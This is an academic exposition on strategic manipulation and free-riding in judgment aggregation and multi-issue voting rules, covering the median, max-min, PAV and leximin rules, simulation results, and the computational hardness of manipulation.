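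A rating form can have the same structure. Suppose a citation is good if its source is reliable and supports the claim next to it. Raters who care only about the final verdict could reject a citation by falsely answering that the source is unreliable or doesn't support the claim, and those answers would be false labels in the training data.

### Estimates and rankings

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to estimates. Their panel of economists agrees that GDP equals productivity per worker times the number of workers, but disagrees about the figures.

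| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since they imply 3,090 billion.

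The two methods differ more when there is only one number to estimate. Suppose five raters score an answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of ten, so that both the average and the median are 6. The last rater can raise the average to 6.4 by reporting a 10. On a panel of $n$ raters, the average moves by $1/n$ of any change in one rater's score, so anyone who finds it too low or too high has a reason to exaggerate. Reporting a 10 wouldn't move the median at all. The rater could change it only by reporting less than 6, which would lower it and take it further from their true view. (Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the same property when they pool raters' reward parameters by the median.)

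When judgments are numerical estimates, Dietrich and List say that a member can manipulate an estimate if the group's value differs from the member's own and a false report would move the group's value in the member's direction. Their Theorem 2 concerns rules that accept every combination of consistent individual estimates. Such a rule can be non-manipulable only if it decides each issue independently and satisfies reinforcement monotonicity, their term for the group's value staying the same when another member adopts it. The average lacks this second property: if half the panel says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15. The median has both properties, and Dietrich and List show that it is non-manipulable.

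The median doesn't guarantee consistency, however, and Theorem 3 shows that the problem is general. It applies whenever at least three values can conflict jointly although any smaller selection of them is compatible, as happens with productivity, workforce and GDP. No non-manipulable rule can then satisfy four further conditions:

- it accepts every combination of consistent individual estimates
- its own estimates are always consistent
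- it treats all members alike
- when the panel splits between two complete sets of estimates, it doesn't favour one because of its content.

The court that requires unanimity for every "yes" violates only the last condition. A single judge who answers "no" to every question overrides two who answer "yes" to every question, but couldn't override them if the answers were reversed.

The economists could instead use a premise-based method, multiplying the median estimates of productivity and workforce. That gives a consistent GDP of 2,756 billion, which Expert 2 considers far too low. Expert 2 also has the lowest estimate of productivity, at 87,000 euros. If they claimed it was 120,000, the median would rise to 116,000 and GDP to 3,016 billion, much closer to their own estimate of 3,393 billion. Like Judge 3, Expert 2 would be accepting a premise they consider less accurate to get a conclusion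 they consider more accurate.

Rankings are connected judgments too. Someone who ranks four answers makes six pairwise comparisons, and their ranking can't put A above B, B above C and C above A. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each voter wants the group's ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. Among rules that treat voters alike and put one option above another whenever every voter does, none is strategyproof with at least five options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The proof uses a computer search, and a proof assistant has verified the theorem.

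Dietrich and List's 2007 theorem also covers rankings, but its strategyproofness condition requires that no voter can gain by lying under any preference that respects closeness. Lederer assumes that voters have one particular preference of this kind, which makes strategyproofness easier to achieve. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the least total disagreement with the voters' rankings, is then strategyproof for up to three options if ties are broken suitably.

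With more options, a voter can gain a lot by lying. Lederer measures this gain by dividing the number of pairs of options on which the voter agrees with the result after lying by the number after voting honestly. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the worst-case ratio for the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45. For a rule that orders the options by the worst rank any voter gives them, it is 8.

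### Egalitarian rules under logical constraints

None of the rules discussed so far in this section is designed to help members who lose often. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study rules that are, in cases where the issues are logically connected. They measure a member's distance from an outcome by the number of issues on which the two differ. On yes-or-no issues, a member's satisfaction is the total number of issues minus this distance.

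The maximin property requires a rule to minimize the largest distance between the outcome and any member, which is the aim of the max-min rule. The equity property requires the smallest possible gap between the distances of the most and least distant members. These properties can conflict. In one of Botan and colleagues' examples, the maximin property selects an outcome at distances of 1 and 3 from two members, while the equity property selects one at a distance of 4 from both, which is worse for each of them.

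Botan and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can have either property. Their proof uses six issues and only four admissible sets of answers: 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Suppose one member truly holds 111000 and another holds 000000. The table gives the distance from each possible outcome to each member's report.

| Outcome | Both honest | First member reports 111111 |
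|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| 110000 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 111000 | 0 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 111111 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 6 |

With honest reports, 110000 has both the smallest maximum distance and the smallest gap, so any rule that minimizes either one must choose it. After the lie, the same is true of 111000, and the first member gets their way on all six issues.

The lie is also a case of free-riding in the strict sense. The first member truly wants "no" on the last three issues, and "no" wins there with or without the lie. By claiming to oppose it, the member seems further from the outcome than they are and gains the third issue as compensation. The logical connections between the issues only restrict the form of the lie. The member can't oppose just one of the last three answers, because the resulting report would be inadmissible.

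Since full strategyproofness cannot be achieved, Botan and colleagues consider whether a rule can prevent two cruder tactics. In no-show manipulation, a member gains by abstaining. In antipodal manipulation, a member gains by reporting the opposite of their true judgment on every issue. Botan and colleagues prove that any rule with the maximin property prevents both tactics, while no rule with the equity property prevents either.

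Leaving ties aside, a member can't make a maximin rule switch to an outcome they prefer by abstaining. Suppose the rule chooses $J$ when everyone takes part, and the largest distance between any member and $J$ is $k$. A member who prefers $J'$ is closer to $J'$ than to $J$, and so is within $k$ of $J'$. Since the rule rejected $J'$, somebody else must be further than $k$ from it. If the member who prefers $J'$ abstains, that other person still takes part and everyone remaining is still within $k$ of $J$, so the rule still won't choose $J'$.

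Equity rules can be manipulated because a member can gain by appearing as dissatisfied as everyone else. In one of Botan and colleagues' agendas, the admissible answers are 00110, 00000, 01110, 10000 and 11111. If one member truly holds 00000 and another holds 01110, an equity rule chooses 00110, which is at a distance of 2 from the first member and 1 from the second. If the first member instead reports 11111, the rule chooses 10000, which appears to be at a distance of 4 from both. This outcome is only 1 away from the first member's true judgment, so the misreport reduces that member's distance from 2 to 1 and increases the other's from 1 to 4.

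Maximin rules protect against only a narrow range of misreporting. In the six-issue example, the member lied successfully by reversing only half of their answers, and neither safeguard covers that kind of lie.

### Repairing contradictions and compensating losers

Members may therefore be tempted to lie about connected judgments either because the rule repairs contradictions or because it compensates members who seem dissatisfied. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) gives an example of manipulation that relies on repair alone. A court's three judges rank four options. Judge 1's order is a, b, d, c, Judge 2's is b, c, a, d, and Judge 3's is d, c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so the court reverses as few majority decisions as it can to get a consistent ranking. The result is a, b, d, c, which agrees with Judge 2 on three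 of the six pairs.

If Judge 2 reports b, c, d, a instead, the closest consistent ranking becomes b, d, c, a, which agrees with Judge 2's true ranking on four pairs. The rule gives Judge 2 no extra weight, but giving up a win on one pair, a over d, changes where the contradiction lies and how the court repairs it. This isn't free-riding, because the false vote reverses the result on that pair.

Free-riding would achieve nothing under this rule. Suppose a member lies about some issues and the outcome changes from $w$ to $w^*$, but the results on those issues stay the same. Since $w$ and $w^*$ agree on those issues, any change in the majorities there affects their distances from the majority position equally. If $w$ was the better choice before the lie, it still is, so $w^*$ can't replace it. The same argument works for rules that minimise total disagreement with all the members. Under premise-based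 voting, a false vote on a premise can affect the verdict only by changing the court's finding on that premise. Other repairs might behave differently, but these are the usual ones.

The argument fails when a rule compensates members for their losses. In the six-issue example, 110000 and 111000 give the same answers on the last three issues, yet reports about those issues determined which of the two won. The max-min rule depends on each member's total distance, so a recorded loss on issues where two outcomes agree can affect the choice between them. This can happen without logical connections, since voters can exploit nearly all the rules that Lackner and colleagues study, and the issues in that study are unconnected.

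The two sources of manipulation also differ in what the liar has to give up. Dokow and Falik prove that, under a rule that minimises total disagreement, no member can gain on one issue without losing on another, whereas a successful free-rider like Boris gains without losing anything.

### When honesty cannot be beaten

Honest reporting is always a best strategy if the rule is independent and monotonic and the members want outcomes close to their own judgments. As Endriss and colleagues explain, independence allows a member to think about one issue at a time. Monotonicity then makes it best to support every proposition they accept and oppose every one they reject. Majority voting on each issue meets both conditions, as does any rule that accepts a proposition once a fixed number of members do. For members who count the issues on which the group agrees with them, the conditions are sufficient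 but not necessary. For example, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof with three options, although it doesn't decide each pair of options independently.

Majority votes on different issues can contradict each other only if the issues are logically connected. A panel that rates answers for accuracy and tone can vote on each separately without contradiction, because any verdict on one is compatible with any verdict on the other. If the panel also asks whether a source is reliable, whether it supports the claim and whether the citation is good, it has to accept occasional contradictions, leave some questions unanswered or use a rule with other drawbacks, such as giving every rater a veto.

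## How free-riding can hurt the free-rider

Boris took little risk when he pretended to oppose citations. Citations were going to win anyway, and a recorded loss could only help him on tone, the only other issue. That reasoning can fail when the panel settles several more issues one at a time. The free-rider's extra weight may win an early issue, which changes how many wins everyone has on record. The free-rider can then lose later issues they would otherwise have won. Free-riding is harmful when it leaves the free-rider with lower true satisfaction than an honest ballot would.

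### One win gained, two lost

An example by Lackner and colleagues has five voters, five issues and the sequential max-min rule. At each step, the rule picks the option that leaves the least satisfied voter with the most wins so far. Ties go to a. These are the honest ballots:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
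| Voter 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
| Voter 4 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Voter 5 | a | a | b | a | b |

Voter 1 can free-ride on issue 2 by claiming to want b. The next table gives the winner of each issue, with and without the lie, and the recorded wins of voters 1 to 5 after that issue.

| | Winner if honest | Wins so far | Winner after the lie | Recorded wins so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | a | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | a | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
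| Issue 2 | a | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | a | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Issue 3 | a | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | b | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| Issue 4 | b | 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | a | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 |
| Issue 5 | b | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | a | 1, 2, 1, 4, 4 |

If everyone is honest, someone will have no wins after issue 1 whichever option the rule picks, so a wins on a tie-break. Issue 2 is unanimous. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then have one win each and disagree about issue 3, so no option can give all three a second win, and a wins on another tie-break. Voter 1 loses on issue 3 and is now the only voter with just one win. This helps voter 1 on issue 4, where b wins despite opposition from three of the five voters because it is the only option that gives voter 1 a second win. On issue 5, the four voters with two wins all want b, so b wins and everyone finishes with three wins.

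Now suppose voter 1 lies on issue 2. Whichever option wins, some voter will still have no recorded wins after that issue, so a still wins on the tie-break. Voter 1 is then the only voter without a recorded win, so the rule awards them issue 3, and the lie has worked so far. But voters 1, 2 and 3 are now tied for the fewest recorded wins, with one each. They want b, b and c on issue 4, and b, a and b on issue 5. No option gives all three a win on either issue, so a wins both on the tie-break. Voter 1 has truly won only issues 2 and 3, for a satisfaction of 2 instead of 3.

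The max-min rule helps the worst-off voters only when a single option helps all of them. Voter 1 did better as the only worst-off voter than when two others who wanted different things were also worst off.

The lie also hurts other voters. Voter 2 drops from three wins to two, and voter 3 from three to one. Voters 4 and 5 rise to four each, but total satisfaction falls from 15 to 13.

A small change to the tie-breaking order would have made the lie profitable. If ties on issue 4 had gone to b, voter 1 would have won that issue after lying. Voter 3 alone would then have been in last place, so the rule would have given issue 5 to b to benefit voter 3. Voter 1 would have finished with four true wins, but still only three by voting honestly, because issue 4 wasn't tied under the honest vote.

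### How the extra weight runs out

Free-riding can also hurt the free-rider under rules that give weight to voters other than the worst-off. Suppose six voters decide four issues by sequential PAV, with ties broken alphabetically.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | a | b | b | c |
| Voter 3 | a | b | c | b |
| Voter 4 | a | a | a | a |
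| Voter 5 | a | a | a | c |
| Voter 6 | a | a | c | a |

With honest ballots, option a wins issue 1 unanimously and issue 2 on a tie-break. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then have one win each and a weight of 1/2, while the other three have two wins each and a weight of 1/3. Option b wins issue 3 with a total weight of 1, against about 0.83 for c. It also wins issue 4, with about 0.83 against 0.67 for each of the other options, so voter 1 wins three of the four issues.

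If voter 1 falsely opposes a on issue 1, a still wins by five votes to one, and voter 1 has a weight of 1 instead of 1/2 on issue 2. The extra weight is enough for b to win issue 2 by 2 to 1.5. Voter 1 now has one recorded win, as many as an honest voter 1 would have at this point, and therefore the same weight of 1/2.

However, the weights of voters 2 and 3, who helped voter 1 win issue 2, have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, while those of voters 4, 5 and 6 have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. As a result, a wins issue 3 by 1 to 0.83. On issue 4, a and b tie at 0.83 and a wins again. Voter 1 finishes with two true wins instead of three.

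Any Thiele rule has this feature if the panel applies it one issue at a time. A false loss raises the voter's weight only until it brings an extra win, which returns the voter's recorded total to what it would have been under honest reporting. The voter is still one true win ahead, but the allies who shared that win now count for less and the opponents who lost count for more. Whether these changes matter depends on who sides with whom on the remaining issues, and Voter 1 happened to need a weakened ally on both.

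### Which rules carry the risk

Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding can be harmful under every sequential Thiele rule except the utilitarian one. For sequential OWA rules, they prove it whenever the weights never increase from the least to the most satisfied voter and, on some panel of at least eight people,

$$\alpha_3 > \alpha_{n-2}$$

This condition requires the third-least satisfied voter to count for more than the third-most satisfied. Sequential leximin meets it because its weights fall at every rank. The sequential max-min rule doesn't, since both of those weights are zero, so the five-voter example covers that rule instead. In all three proofs, the free-rider gains one issue and then loses two.

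These results don't cover some rules that are nearly utilitarian. One example is an OWA rule that counts everyone equally except the most satisfied voter, who counts for less. Voters can exploit its sequential version by free-riding, but the proofs don't show whether free-riding can also hurt them. The 2023 paper left open whether the utilitarian rule is the only sequential OWA rule under which free-riding never hurts the free-rider.

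### Why leximin is safe when it compares whole outcomes

Under the leximin rule applied to all issues at once, free-riding can help the free-rider but never hurts them. Lackner and colleagues prove this by looking at how the lie changes the comparison between two outcomes.

Suppose a voter would get their preferred result on five issues by voting honestly, but on only four by free-riding on one issue. By the definition of free-riding, the issue they lied about has the same winner in both outcomes. The lie therefore hides one win in each outcome, so the voter appears to have four wins in the honest outcome and three in the new one. The lie doesn't change anyone else's recorded satisfaction with either outcome.

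Leximin first compares how many voters have no wins in each outcome, then how many have one, and so on. It selects the outcome with fewer voters at the first number of wins where these counts differ. The lie doesn't change the counts for zero, one or two wins, because the voter has more than two wins in either outcome. If the outcomes differ in any of those counts, leximin makes the same choice as it would without the lie.

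At level three, the lie adds the voter to the new outcome's count but not to the honest outcome's. If the new outcome still has no more people at that level than the honest outcome, it had fewer before the lie, and leximin would have chosen it then. If it has more, leximin rejects it now. The lie therefore can't cause a switch to the outcome that is worse for the voter, and the same reasoning covers drops of any other size.

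The 2023 paper proved this for leximin and left other rules that compare whole outcomes as an open problem. A similar argument works for Thiele rules. If a voter has $s$ wins in an outcome, hiding one lowers that outcome's score by $f(s)$, the value of the last win. Since $f$ never increases, the outcome that gives the voter fewer wins loses at least as many points as the other. Under PAV, the lie in the example would lower the honest outcome's score by 1/5 and the worse outcome's by 1/4, so the worse outcome can't overtake. The same holds when the voter hides several wins at once.

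The max-min rule is also safe when it compares whole outcomes. The lie can change the rule's choice only by lowering the honest outcome's minimum, which makes the free-rider appear to be the worst-off person in that outcome. But the free-rider appears even worse off in any outcome that truly gives them less, so the rule does not prefer such an outcome.

A sequential rule decides issues one at a time, without comparing whole outcomes. When voter 1's lie changes the decision on issue 3 in the five-voter example, the rule doesn't take into account how this will affect issues 4 and 5. Comparing whole outcomes removes that danger for the free-rider, but voters can still have a reason to free-ride, as Boris did under the max-min rule.

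### How often it goes wrong

The proofs show that harm is possible but not how common it is, so Lackner and colleagues ran simulations with sequential rules. Each election had 20 voters, placed at random points in a square and kept there for all 20 issues. Each issue had four options, also at random points. A voter approved the nearest option and any other that was at most 20 per cent further away. The researchers generated 1,000 such elections. For each voter and issue, they checked whether the voter could free-ride on that issue alone and, if so, how doing so would change the voter's true satisfaction.

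They compared two series of rules that run from the utilitarian rule towards leximin. In the Thiele series, a voter's $i$-th win counts

$$f_x(i) = i^{-x}$$

so $x = 0$ gives the utilitarian rule, $x = 1$ gives PAV, and larger values come closer and closer to leximin. The OWA series has the weights

$$\alpha_x = \Big(\underbrace{1, \dots, 1}_{n-x}, \; \frac{1}{kn}, \; \frac{1}{k^2n^2}, \; \dots\Big)$$

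for $n$ voters and $k$ issues. It treats everyone equally except for the $x$ most satisfied voters, whose weights fall away steeply. Here $x = 0$ is the utilitarian rule again, and $x = 19$ is leximin for a panel of 20.

When a rule was further from the utilitarian one, more voters had at least one chance to gain by free-riding, and more had at least one chance to hurt themselves by it. Some voters could gain by free-riding on one issue and hurt themselves by free-riding on another.

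To measure the risk, the researchers counted, for each voter, the issues on which free-riding would be harmful and those on which it would be successful, meaning that it would raise the voter's true satisfaction:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{successful}}$$

They then averaged this over all voters who had at least one such issue and over all elections, which gave 3.7 per cent for sequential PAV and 17.2 per cent for sequential leximin.

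These figures exclude attempts that make no difference. If a voter could free-ride on ten issues, and would gain on three, lose on one and notice no change on six, the risk would be 25%, although only one attempt in ten does any harm. A 2023 poster by Lackner and colleagues states that in some settings free-riding leads to a worse outcome "up to 20%" of the time. If that refers to the same measure, it is a share of the attempts that make a difference, not of all attempts.

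The share is averaged over voters, so a voter with one consequential opportunity counts as much as a voter with ten. The share across all opportunities could therefore be somewhat higher or lower.

Both successful and harmful free-riding become rarer as the panel grows, because one voter's weight is less likely to decide an issue. For large electorates, Lackner and colleagues suggest studying groups that free-ride together, which would require assumptions about how the members coordinate. Both kinds of free-riding become much more common with more issues, because a false ballot has more time to influence later decisions. Changing the number of options made little difference. The researchers describe these effects only as trends, without figures, but they report that harmful free-riding remained widespread in their further simulations.

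The simulated voters keep the same positions from issue to issue, so neighbours tend to agree repeatedly. Free-riding may be riskier on a panel whose alliances shift more, as in the six-voter example, but the simulations didn't test this.

The percentages come from the 2023 paper. The abstract of the journal version gives none, but it still describes the individual risk as "non-negligible".

### Whether the risk is a deterrent

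In Lackner and colleagues' figures, most free-riding attempts that make any difference help the free-rider. For the average voter, about 96 per cent of these attempts succeed under sequential PAV and about 83 per cent under sequential leximin. They conclude that the allure of free-riding is "smaller than one could intuitively assume", which is true if one assumed that free-riding is always safe.

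Consider a voter who wants to maximise expected satisfaction and treats the average risk $p$ as the chance that a consequential attempt will fail. Let $G$ be the average gain from a success and $L$ the average loss from a failure. Free-riding then pays on average if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{L}{G} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is about 26 for sequential PAV and 4.8 for sequential leximin. Honesty is better on average only if the average loss from free-riding is more than that many times the average gain. Attempts that change nothing reduce the expected gain from free-riding but don't turn it into a loss.

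The simulations recorded only whether satisfaction rose or fell, so they can't show how large the losses were. In both examples above, the free-rider ended up one win short. Losses could be larger over 20 issues, but they seem unlikely to average five times the gains, let alone 26 times.

The risk deters cautious people more. Suppose that gains and losses are usually one issue each, and that a voter minds losing an issue six times as much as they enjoy winning one. This voter would be honest under sequential leximin, where the break-even ratio is 4.8, but would still free-ride under sequential PAV. A panel therefore can't rely on the risk to deter members who are willing to gamble. Choosing a riskier rule wouldn't help much either, because in the simulations, the rules that made free-riding more dangerous also gave more voters a chance to profit from it.

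All these figures are for a voter who picks opportunities without knowing which lies will succeed. A voter who knew this in advance would run no risk, though working it out is generally hard.

The simulations also test only one lie by one voter on one issue. A voter may lie on several issues, and a second lie could add to the effect of the first or undo it. More importantly, several voters may lie at once. In the opening example, Boris and Chen could both pretend to oppose citations, each hoping to win on tone. The only outcome that then gives everyone a win, according to the ballots, is a formal tone with no citations. Nobody gets citations, although all three members wanted them. Boris and Chen win nothing, while honesty would have given them one win each.

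This wouldn't count as harmful free-riding in the simulations, because citations lose. But it is still a risk for anyone who tries to free-ride, even under a rule that compares whole outcomes. Boris wins two issues if he alone lies, none if Chen lies too, and one if he is honest, whatever Chen does. So he gains on average by lying only if he thinks the chance that Chen will also lie is below one half. Even a lone free-rider can make an option lose by overestimating its support. An estimate of the risk of trying to free-ride would have to include such failures, and would presumably be higher than the simulations' figure.

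### Disapproval in small groups

In a small group, the other members may notice the free-riding. Lackner and colleagues give the example of a committee organising a party, where one member opposes a pub that everyone likes in order to get more say over the date. If the others know how much this person likes the pub, they will suspect that the opposition is strategic, and the free-rider may lose their goodwill. Lackner and colleagues argue that such social consequences, together with the risk of a worse outcome, may make free-riding less relevant in practice than the theory suggests.

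This deterrent works best where free-riding is most tempting. A single vote matters most in a small group, where people also tend to know each other's tastes. Opposing an option is safest when everybody else supports it, but that is also when a vote against it is easiest to notice.

However, the others can disapprove of a free-rider only if they see the ballots and know what each member wants. A secret ballot hides the votes, and strangers on a panel usually don't know each other's preferences. A group can also suspect an honest member who doesn't like the pub. If members expect that suspicion, some may hide real objections to avoid looking like free-riders, and their ballots will then be false too.

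## What a voter must know to free-ride successfully

Boris could check his lie against a table of six outcomes because he knew everyone's ballots and the panel had only two issues to decide. Most voters know less, but to free-ride successfully they have to know which option will win an issue, whether it will still win without their support, and how their apparent loss will change the results on all the other issues.

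If Boris overestimates the support for citations, his lie can make citations lose, as happened when Chen lied too. Better information would prevent that mistake, but on a larger panel, even a voter who has seen every ballot may be unable to work out how a lie would change the result.

### Rules that compare whole outcomes

Lackner and colleagues prove that finding the winner of an issue is NP-hard under every Thiele rule except the utilitarian one. The same is true of OWA rules whose weights never increase from the least to the most satisfied voter and aren't all equal. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solved every case of it quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. For the max-min rule, Elkind and colleagues show that telling whether some outcome gives every voter at least one win is NP-hard, even if each voter approves exactly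 one option per issue.

The proofs translate a known hard problem, vertex cover, into an election. An example of vertex cover is deciding whether a town can put cameras at $k$ road junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. This can be very hard in a large town, even if exactly three streets meet at every junction.

For PAV, Lackner and colleagues' election has $k$ camera issues and one final issue. Each street has one voter, and there are as many spare voters as street voters. On each camera issue, a street's voter approves the two junctions at the ends of that street, and each spare voter approves only an option of their own. On the final issue, every voter approves only an option of their own. Ties on that issue go to the street voters first and then to spare voter 1.

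Every junction has three supporters, and under PAV a voter's first win counts for more than their second. The rule therefore spreads the camera wins over as many streets as possible. If $k$ cameras can cover the town, every street voter gets a win, and the final issue goes to spare voter 1, who has none. Otherwise, some street voter still has no win and gets the final issue. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether spare voter 1 wins the final issue could therefore solve the camera problem quickly.

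The smallest such town has four junctions and six streets, one between every two junctions. Two cameras leave one street uncovered, so with two camera issues the final issue goes to the voter for that street. Three cameras cover every street, so with three camera issues the final issue goes to spare voter 1.

Sometimes a voter knows the winner without calculation, because its support is overwhelming or a pollster has published a forecast. The voter still has to find out whether it would win without their support, and Lackner and colleagues prove that this is also hard. Their proof uses the same camera election, except that spare voter 2 now truly wants spare voter 1's option on the final issue. That option is certain to win because it has two supporters with no other wins. If spare voter 2 pretends to want something else, the election is the same as before, and the option wins only if the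 cameras can cover the town. In the small town, spare voter 2 can free-ride with three camera issues, but with two, the attempt makes the option lose.

This result covers every Thiele rule except the utilitarian one, as well as leximin and many other OWA rules. The connection is reversed under the max-min rule, where a voter in a similar election can free-ride exactly when the cameras can't cover the town. Somebody then wins nothing under every possible outcome, so all outcomes tie and the voter's ballot doesn't affect the final issue. The problem is then coNP-hard, which is no easier in practice. All these results also apply to generalised free-riding, in which the winner may change to another option the voter likes.

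Finding any profitable lie, rather than just a way to free-ride, may be harder still. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, study voters who list the options they object to, under a rule that minimizes the number of overruled objections for the voter who has the most. They place the problem of finding a profitable misreport at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete ones instantly. The problem is harder because there are many possible lies, and computing the outcome of each is already hard.

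### Rules that settle one issue at a time

Sequential rules remove part of this difficulty, because anyone with the ballots can compute the result by going through the issues in order. A voter can test a lie by running the rule twice, once with the honest ballot and once with the false one.

Choosing which lies to tell is hard because there are so many possibilities. A voter who would win twenty issues by voting honestly could instead oppose the winner on any combination of them, which gives over a million combinations even before the voter decides what to support instead. The lies also interact, because each one changes the weights that determine the effect of later lies.

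Lackner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a voter can gain from any pattern of free-riding is NP-complete under the sequential max-min rule. They prove the same for sequential Thiele rules in which each win counts for less than the one before, as in sequential PAV, and for those that count the first few wins equally before the decline starts. Finding the best pattern is at least as hard.

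The proof for Thiele rules uses groups of three issues that work like switches. If the voter free-rides on the first issue of a group, they win the second and lose the third, while if they are honest, they lose the second and win the third. Either way they get the outcome they want on two of the three issues, but the choice affects which other voters have won and how much weight those voters have at the end. The voter wins the last issue of the election only if the switches meet a list of conditions. Each condition names a position for each of three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. Finding a setting that meets every condition is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete.

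For some other sequential rules, Lackner and colleagues prove hardness only for generalised free-riding. These include sequential leximin and a sequential Thiele rule whose values fall, stay level for a while and then fall again, such as 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Free-riding in the strict sense might be easier to plan under these rules.

All these results assume that the voter knows every ballot on every issue, including the later ones. If the issues come up over several months, the other voters may not have formed an opinion on the later ones. In the six-voter example of harmful free-riding, voter 1 could have seen from the ballots on the first two issues that the lie would win issue 2, but would have needed the ballots on issues 3 and 4 to see that it would also lose both of those.

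### Whether the difficulty protects a panel

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real elections are small or simple. Elkind and colleagues give an efficient method for finding max-min outcomes when there are few voters, however many issues they face. When there are few issues, a voter can list every outcome, since four issues with three options each give only 81. Twenty issues with four options each give over a trillion, but modern solvers can often find the best outcome without checking them all. Lackner and colleagues accept that, because of such solvers, hardness does not guarantee protection against free-riding. Endriss and colleagues give a similar warning about judgment aggregation.

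A panel that uses one of these rules has to compute the outcome itself. If it has software that can do this, a voter with the same software and the ballots can test a lie by rerunning the program. With twenty issues and four options each, there are at most 160 false ballots that leave out the winner of a single issue, so the voter could try them all. The difficulty of computing outcomes therefore protects most against free-riding in elections where the panel would struggle to apply its own rule.

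Lackner and colleagues reply that the main appeal of free-riding is its simplicity. Someone who can solve hard computational problems might as well look for the best lie of any kind, not just the best way to free-ride. This is a good answer to the worry that free-riding is especially dangerous because anyone can do it without much thought. It is less reassuring for a panel that wants honest ballots, since a capable manipulator may still find a profitable lie, whether by free-riding or not.

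Voters can also free-ride by guessing. In the simulations of sequential PAV, most single-issue lies that made any difference helped the liar, so a voter who picked one without calculating its effect would have been more likely to gain than lose.

There is more evidence on guessing in elections with a single winner. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network knew its own voter's preferences but saw only a summary of how the electorate would vote, such as which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. Under two of the three methods used to generate elections, large enough networks learned to gain on average from that summary under all eight voting rules tested, including Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate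 when the number of candidates can grow without limit.

In the third kind of election, where voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks did not gain from manipulating under three of the rules, including Nanson's. Gains also depended on the kind of information the networks received. Networks given only the name of the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly achieved 30 to 40 per cent of a fully informed manipulator's gain under instant-runoff voting, but almost nothing, or a loss, under two other rules.

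Holliday and colleagues tested elections with at most six candidates, not the large elections that hardness results are about. Their experiments suggest that a voter on a panel of ordinary size can often do without an exact calculation. However, each election had only one issue, so a network never had to predict how a lie would affect later decisions, which is the hardest part of free-riding under a sequential rule.

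### Lies that need no information about others

Some lies are attractive even to a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots. The economists Troyan and Morrill introduced a test for them, which compares the best and worst cases of lying with those of honesty. A rule is *not obviously manipulable* if no lie improves on honesty in either comparison. In the notation used earlier for strategyproofness, every voter $v$ with honest report $R_v$ and every false report $R'_v$ must satisfy

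$$\min_{R_{-v}} u_v\big(F(R_v, R_{-v})\big) \;\ge\; \min_{R_{-v}} u_v\big(F(R'_v, R_{-v})\big)$$

and the same inequality with max in place of min. Each side covers everything the others might report, so the worst case for honesty and the worst case for the lie may come from different ballots. According to *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022), Troyan and Morrill proved that the obvious lies are exactly those that a person can recognise without thinking through the others' possible reports one by one.

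Every strategyproof rule passes this test, and so do many that aren't strategyproof. Elkind and colleagues prove that max-min rules fail it in general, however they break ties, as long as they don't use a lottery.

Their example has two voters, here called Gita and Hugo, and two issues, each with options x and y. Voters may leave an issue blank but must approve something on at least one. Suppose both leave issue 1 blank, and on issue 2 Gita approves x and Hugo approves y. One of them must end up with nothing, so the rule has to break a tie. Say it chooses x. (If it chose y, Hugo could use the same trick that Gita uses here.)

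Now suppose Gita would be happy with either option on issue 1. If she reports this and Hugo votes as before, the rule chooses y on issue 2, because she wins issue 1 whichever option is chosen and he can win only issue 2. So the worst she can do by reporting honestly is to win one issue.

If Gita leaves issue 1 blank instead, she can have a recorded win only if x wins issue 2. If Hugo approves something on issue 1 or accepts x on issue 2, the rule can give both of them a win, but only by choosing x on issue 2. If he does neither, the ballots are the same as in the original tie, which goes to x. Gita therefore wins both issues whatever Hugo does. This is generalised free-riding, because she hides her approval of an option that wins anyway, and she only needs to know how the rule breaks ties.

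The same weakness appears when a group divides goods among its members. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) shows that every method that maximises the smallest utility is obviously manipulable, even if it uses a lottery. In the proof's example, with three people and four items, one person can raise their worst case from 0.1 to 0.3 by lying.

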